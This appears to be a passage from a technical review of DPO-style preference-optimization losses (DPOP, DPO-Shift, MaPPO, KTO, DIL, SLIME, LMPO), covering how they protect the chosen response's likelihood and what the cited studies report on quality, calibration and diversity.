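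Yu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model ranked first among open-weight models on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software problems. On SWE-bench Verified it ranked fourth, behind models with more than 350 billion parameters. The rankings do not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the system also generates many attempts and uses a separate selector to choose the best one. However, they report more varied attempts and better results than with standard DPO when sampling many attempts.

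### The effect of the target margin

None of these studies measures output diversity while varying only the target margin. SPL comes closest, because a larger α reduces the likelihood gap that represents a given preference. If 80% of people prefer A and the reference model is indifferent, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the ideal gap from 13.9 to 6.9. But raising α also weakens the reference model's influence and changes the size of the training steps.

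In theory, a target margin should reduce diversity when annotators disagree. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, raising SimPO's γ from 0 to 1 increases the ideal scaled gap between the two responses from 0.41 to 0.73, so the policy favours the majority's choice more strongly. When every pair has only one label, the ideal gap is infinite with or without a margin, so the margin's effect depends on how long training continues. One could test this directly by training copies of one supervised model on the same pairs, changing only γ, and measuring diversity among responses of similar quality.

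## Losses and data choices that protect the chosen response

DPO gives the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equal weight, and for many pairs this makes both responses less likely. Most remedies raise the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight. Within a range of ratios called the disentanglement band, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response less likely. Above the band, both become more likely. If the gradients have squared lengths of 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low and both responses become less likely.

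### Rewarding the chosen likelihood

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

loss = −log σ(z − λ max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen)))

where z is DPO's scaled gap. Below the reference level, the weight ratio is 1 + λ/β. At or above it, the ratio is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. With β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.05 gives a ratio of 1.5, inside the example's band. Setting λ to 1 gives 11, which would raise the rejected response too until the chosen one regained its reference level.

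In principle, this penalty need not distort the implied preference probability. It never lowers the loss, and it is zero when both responses are at least as likely as under the reference model. If the model can meet that condition, the loss is still lowest where σ(z) equals the share of votes.

Other methods add a supervised term, −λ log π(chosen), which never switches off. CPO adds it to a preference loss without a reference model. Regularized preference optimization (RPO), by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), and iterative reasoning preference optimization, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), add it to DPO. The weight ratio becomes

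1 + λ/(βσ(−z))

With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, this ratio is 21 at the start of training. Iterative reasoning preference optimization divides the supervised term by the response's length, which lowers the starting ratio to 1.2 for a 100-token response. The ratio then grows as the preference term shrinks, reaching 3.1 at z = 3. Late training therefore increasingly resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

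In Yuan and colleagues' runs on the TL;DR summaries, DPOP raised the chosen log-probability, as CPO did.

### Pushing less on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term by a number f between 0 and 1. If s_w and s_l are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the reference model, the loss is

loss = −log σ(βs_w − fβs_l)

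and the weight ratio is 1/f. Yang and colleagues compare one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same model. For a pair with gradients a and b and step factor C, the differences are

extra change in chosen log-probability = (1 − f) × C × a·b

extra change in the gap = (1 − f) × C × (a·b − ‖b‖²)

Their theorem states the second result for a smoothed share of correctly ranked pairs, which has the same sign for each pair. In the example, DPO changes the chosen log-probability by −1 and the gap by +3, in units of C. With f = 2/3, the changes are +0.67 and +1.67, so the chosen response becomes more likely, but the gap grows more slowly than under DPO.

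The theorem gives the size of the trade-off, but its direction depends on the gradients. Yang and colleagues measured these gradients for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so the trade-off is usual but not universal. The formulas use the same C for both losses, which is exact only while the rejected response's likelihood equals its reference value.

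Lowering f raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and reduced the share of correctly ranked pairs. Response quality did not rise and fall with that likelihood. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of ten, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

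No fixed value of f beat DPO for Qwen, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. Yang and colleagues warn that a small f can make the model overfit the chosen answers. Setting f to 1.05 was worse, as Llama soon produced unreadable text.

They also report perplexity on held-out chosen responses as evidence of quality. It was 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. But perplexity on chosen responses is just another measure of the chosen likelihood, so it isn't independent evidence of quality. Their win-rate test has a similar problem, because the judge also scored how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer.

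*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but gives each pair its own coefficient, Δ, which is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, on a scale of 0 to 1. If two correct solutions to a word problem score 0.95 and 0.91, Δ is 0.04, so the rejected solution gets only 4% of the chosen one's weight. If the chosen response scores near 1 and the rejected one near 0, the update is nearly the same as DPO's.

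On held-out pairs with a score difference (Δ) of at most 0.1, DPO made both responses less likely in 75.9% of cases and MaPPO in 22.6%. The chosen response's average log-probability per token fell by 0.183 under DPO and rose by 0.030 under MaPPO. The two methods differed less on pairs with larger score differences.

MaPPO also gave better responses than DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, human raters preferred MaPPO's response on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO lowered the same model's accuracy from 81.7% to 71.3%, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1%. Lan and colleagues did not test a constant coefficient, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from adapting the coefficient to each pair.

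If both responses become more likely by the same factor, DPO's loss stays the same, but a coefficient f below 1 makes the loss fall, whichever response people preferred. For example, if f = 0.9 and both scaled changes, βs_w and βs_l, equal 2, the formula gives each response a 55% chance of beating the other. These chances add up to 110%, so they no longer work as preference probabilities.

### Scoring each response separately

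Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), needs no pairs, only responses labelled desirable or undesirable. As *SLIME* summarizes it, the loss is

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(s − z_0))] for a desirable response

λ_U × σ(β(s − z_0)) for an undesirable one

where s is the change in log-probability since the reference model and z_0 is an estimate of the KL divergence from that model. DIL and DDRO, by contrast, build on density-ratio estimation, which estimates how much more likely an item is under one distribution than under another. Here the ratio is π/π_ref. DIL has three versions. The table gives the gradient weights, which for DIL and DDRO come from Chen and colleagues, and the ratio after both responses have become ten times less likely. The function σ'(t) is σ(t)σ(−t), the slope of the logistic function.

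| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Ratio after the joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | λ_D βσ'(β(s_w − z_0)) | λ_U βσ'(β(s_l − z_0)) | λ_D/λ_U |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−s_w) | σ(s_l) | 10 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | exp(s_l) | 10 |
| DIL-LSIF | exp(s_w) | exp(2s_l) | 10 |
| DDRO | 1 | exp(s_l)/(2 − exp(s_l)) | 19 |

With λ_D = λ_U, every ratio in the table starts at 1, as in DPO. The density-ratio losses correct a joint fall automatically, but KTO's ratio does not change. KTO's weight on a chosen response also shrinks when the response's log-probability falls far below its value under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and z_0 = 0, a fall of 50 nats makes the weight 38 times smaller, so KTO does little to raise the response's probability again.

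The correction can also be too strong, because the log-probability of a whole response often changes by tens of nats. Once a rejected response has fallen by 20 nats, its weight under DIL-UKL is about 2 × 10^−9, and the pair contributes only supervised training on the chosen response. Under DIL-LSIF, the weight on a chosen response can instead grow too large, reaching 22,000 times its original value after a rise of 10 nats.

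### Rescaling the updates during training

Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its length, so that the step points along a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖. The weight ratio is then ‖b‖/‖a‖, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. If ρ is the cosine similarity of the gradients, the changes are

chosen: proportional to ‖a‖(1 − ρ)

rejected: proportional to −‖b‖(1 − ρ)

To first order, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses always move in opposite directions, but they move slowly when the responses are similar. At a similarity of ρ = 0.85, the chosen response gains only 15% of what it would gain without the rejected term.

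Their other proposal, sparse preference optimization, changes the gradients. It learns a mask that selects tokens in each response, computes the gap from those tokens alone and penalizes the number selected. For "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the ideal mask would drop only "sentiment", the shared word that causes the entanglement. Yuan and colleagues present both designs as possibilities and report no experiments with them.

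Chen and colleagues balance the ratio with "reward calibration". Here "calibration" means rebalancing the updates, not matching probabilities to observed frequencies. If the current ratio is r and the target is r* = ‖b‖/‖a‖, the method multiplies the chosen weight by √(r*/r) and divides the rejected weight by the same number. In the example, DPO's ratio is 1 and the target is 1.5, so the factors are 1.22 and 0.82. This rebalancing does not change the value of the loss. To keep the method stable, they average the ratios over recent steps. With this method, training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

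With reward calibration, the probability of the rejected response fell while that of the chosen response did not for more of training. The next table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rebalanced | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
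| CPO | 35.9 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.4 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| DDRO | 16.5 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 45.2 |

The two large gains for Mistral look suspect. Without rebalancing, the DPO and DDRO models have identical scores on three benchmarks, including 22.7% on ARC's four-option questions, which is about chance. Yet the same DPO model solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as the unaffected models. A fault in the evaluation could explain this. Most of the other differences are smaller than the standard errors on individual benchmarks. Better evidence comes from open-ended questions, where the rebalanced DPO version of Pythia-2.8B won 70.6% of comparisons with the ordinary one. The figure was 51.4% for DIL-BCE, whose ratio was already well placed.

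### Losses that combine several protections

*SLIME*, published in February 2026, uses no reference model and adds three terms. One is a supervised term on the chosen response. Another penalizes tokens in the rejected response that become too unlikely:

λ_l × average over tokens of softplus(−log π(token) − δ)^p

where softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(t)), δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5. The third term widens the gap per token, Δ, until it reaches a hard limit of 1.5:

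max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5(Δ − 1))

The penalty on unlikely tokens can reverse the usual downward push on rejected tokens. When the gap is zero, this happens to rejected tokens with a probability below about 0.016. This should reduce the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down unlikely outputs. Once the gap passes 1.5, the third term vanishes and the other two push both responses up.

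The experiments fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
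| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest in every comparison except Arena-Hard with Llama. The paper attributes SimPO's poor results to a loss of probability on the chosen responses, but it reports no likelihoods. Tuning could also be the cause, because SimPO ran with γ = 0.2 for every model, below the range its inventors recommend. Removing the supervised term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score to 5.21, the largest drop of any single removal. Removing the penalty on unlikely tokens lowered it to 5.74. Part of this drop may be noise, because changing the penalty's exponent moved the score between 5.66 and 6.15 with no clear trend.

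Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, modify SimPO's loss instead (LMPO). They replace the constant target margin with a constant offset plus λ times a standardized version of

m = (1 − p_w) × (1 − (p_w − p_l)^5)

where p_w and p_l are the average token probabilities of the two responses, adjusted for length. For p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3, the fifth power is 0.00001, so m is almost exactly 1 − p_w. In practice the extra term is a reward for a likely chosen response, placed inside the logistic function.

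Li and colleagues compared LMPO with seven other losses, including IPO, CPO and KTO. The table shows the results for DPO, SimPO and LMPO. The first three columns of results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last three are win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | LMPO | DPO | SimPO | LMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
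| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 16.3 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 26.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.3 |

LMPO roughly matched SimPO, often with shorter responses, but did worse in mathematics. On Llama-3-Base, the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell less than under SimPO, while the gap between them was similar. On Mistral-Base, raising λ from 0.05 to 1.0 made the chosen responses much less likely, the opposite of what one would expect from the formula, but the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%.

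### The case for on-policy pairs

Changing the data may help when changing the loss does not. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if the probabilities of all compared responses shrink by the same factor. The freed probability can go to any responses outside the data.

With a fixed dataset, the loss does not correct this. With on-policy pairs, the policy soon samples the responses that gained probability, and an annotator can reject the bad ones in the next round. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds in which the current model becomes the new reference and supplies new pairs. They also argue for including more high-quality responses, so that the data cover the region where the best answers lie.

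Lan and colleagues ran experiments with one round and with three. The model being trained generated every pair, but in the single-round runs, all of them came from the starting model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO, one round | DPO, three rounds | MaPPO, one round | MaPPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 |
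| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

Fresh pairs helped Llama a lot, Qwen a little, and Mistral only when combined with MaPPO. Mistral and Qwen gained more from changing the loss. On-policy pairs also did not prevent displacement in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where most pairs contrasted two similar refusals. Fresh sampling can show which responses gained probability, but this helps only if training continues long enough to correct the shift.

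### What the studies measured

The next table shows what the main experiments measured for each method. "Answer calibration" means how closely confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers.

| Method | Study | Chosen likelihood | Answer calibration | Diversity | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Yuan and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| DPO with a supervised term | Razin and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
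| CPO, DIL, DDRO | Chen and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| KTO | Li and colleagues (LMPO) | no | no | no | yes |
| DPO-Shift | Yang and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| MaPPO | Lan and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| Normalized and sparse updates | Yuan and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Reward calibration | Chen and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| SLIME | *SLIME* | no | no | no | yes |
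| LMPO | Li and colleagues (LMPO) | yes | no | no | yes |

Two columns contain no "yes". Lan and colleagues describe MaPPO's policies as better calibrated, and *SLIME* warns that suppressing rejected responses hurts diversity, but neither paper tests its claim.

### Does a higher chosen likelihood help?

Higher chosen likelihood sometimes accompanies better task quality. MaPPO raised both likelihood and quality, as did a mild DPO-Shift on Llama. But the DPO-Shift runs with the highest chosen likelihood had the lowest scores, and LMPO's best win rate came with its lowest chosen likelihood. In the refusal experiment, filtering pairs by CHES score raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did, although the chosen refusals became less likely.

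How a method protects the chosen response should affect calibration more than how likely that response remains. In the earlier example of yes/no questions where "yes" is correct 60% of the time, DPO's loss at β = 0.05 is lowest when the model is almost certain of "yes". Adding a supervised term with λ = 1 moves the minimum to a probability of 0.605, close to the correct 0.60, because the supervised term alone is smallest at the true frequency. DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 still gives "yes" a probability above 0.99. These results are calculated for an ideal model, and nobody has run the comparison experimentally. They also apply only when the chosen responses answer the kind of question being tested. Supervised training on essays and advice can worsen calibration on exam questions, as instruction tuning often does.

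There is reason to expect that protecting the chosen response reduces diversity. Probabilities sum to one, so making the chosen response more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including good answers that no annotator saw. Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers, each with probability 0.08, and the dataset marks one as chosen. If training raises that answer to 0.50 and shrinks everything else in proportion, the effective number of good answers, measured by the exponential of the entropy, falls from 10 to 5.2. If training instead lowers it to 0.01 and raises everything else in proportion, the number falls only to 9.4.

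If each prompt has only one chosen response, a supervised term is minimized when the model always writes that response. Real models stay far from that point because training stops early and they generalize to similar wordings. But the same kind of training removed most of Olmo 3's diversity during its supervised stage, where the examples came from a narrow set of sources.

The argument is weaker under the squeezing effect, where displaced probability gathers on the outputs that were already most likely instead of spreading out. In that case, protecting varied chosen responses could preserve diversity. Which effect is larger probably depends on how varied the chosen responses are compared with the model's own output.
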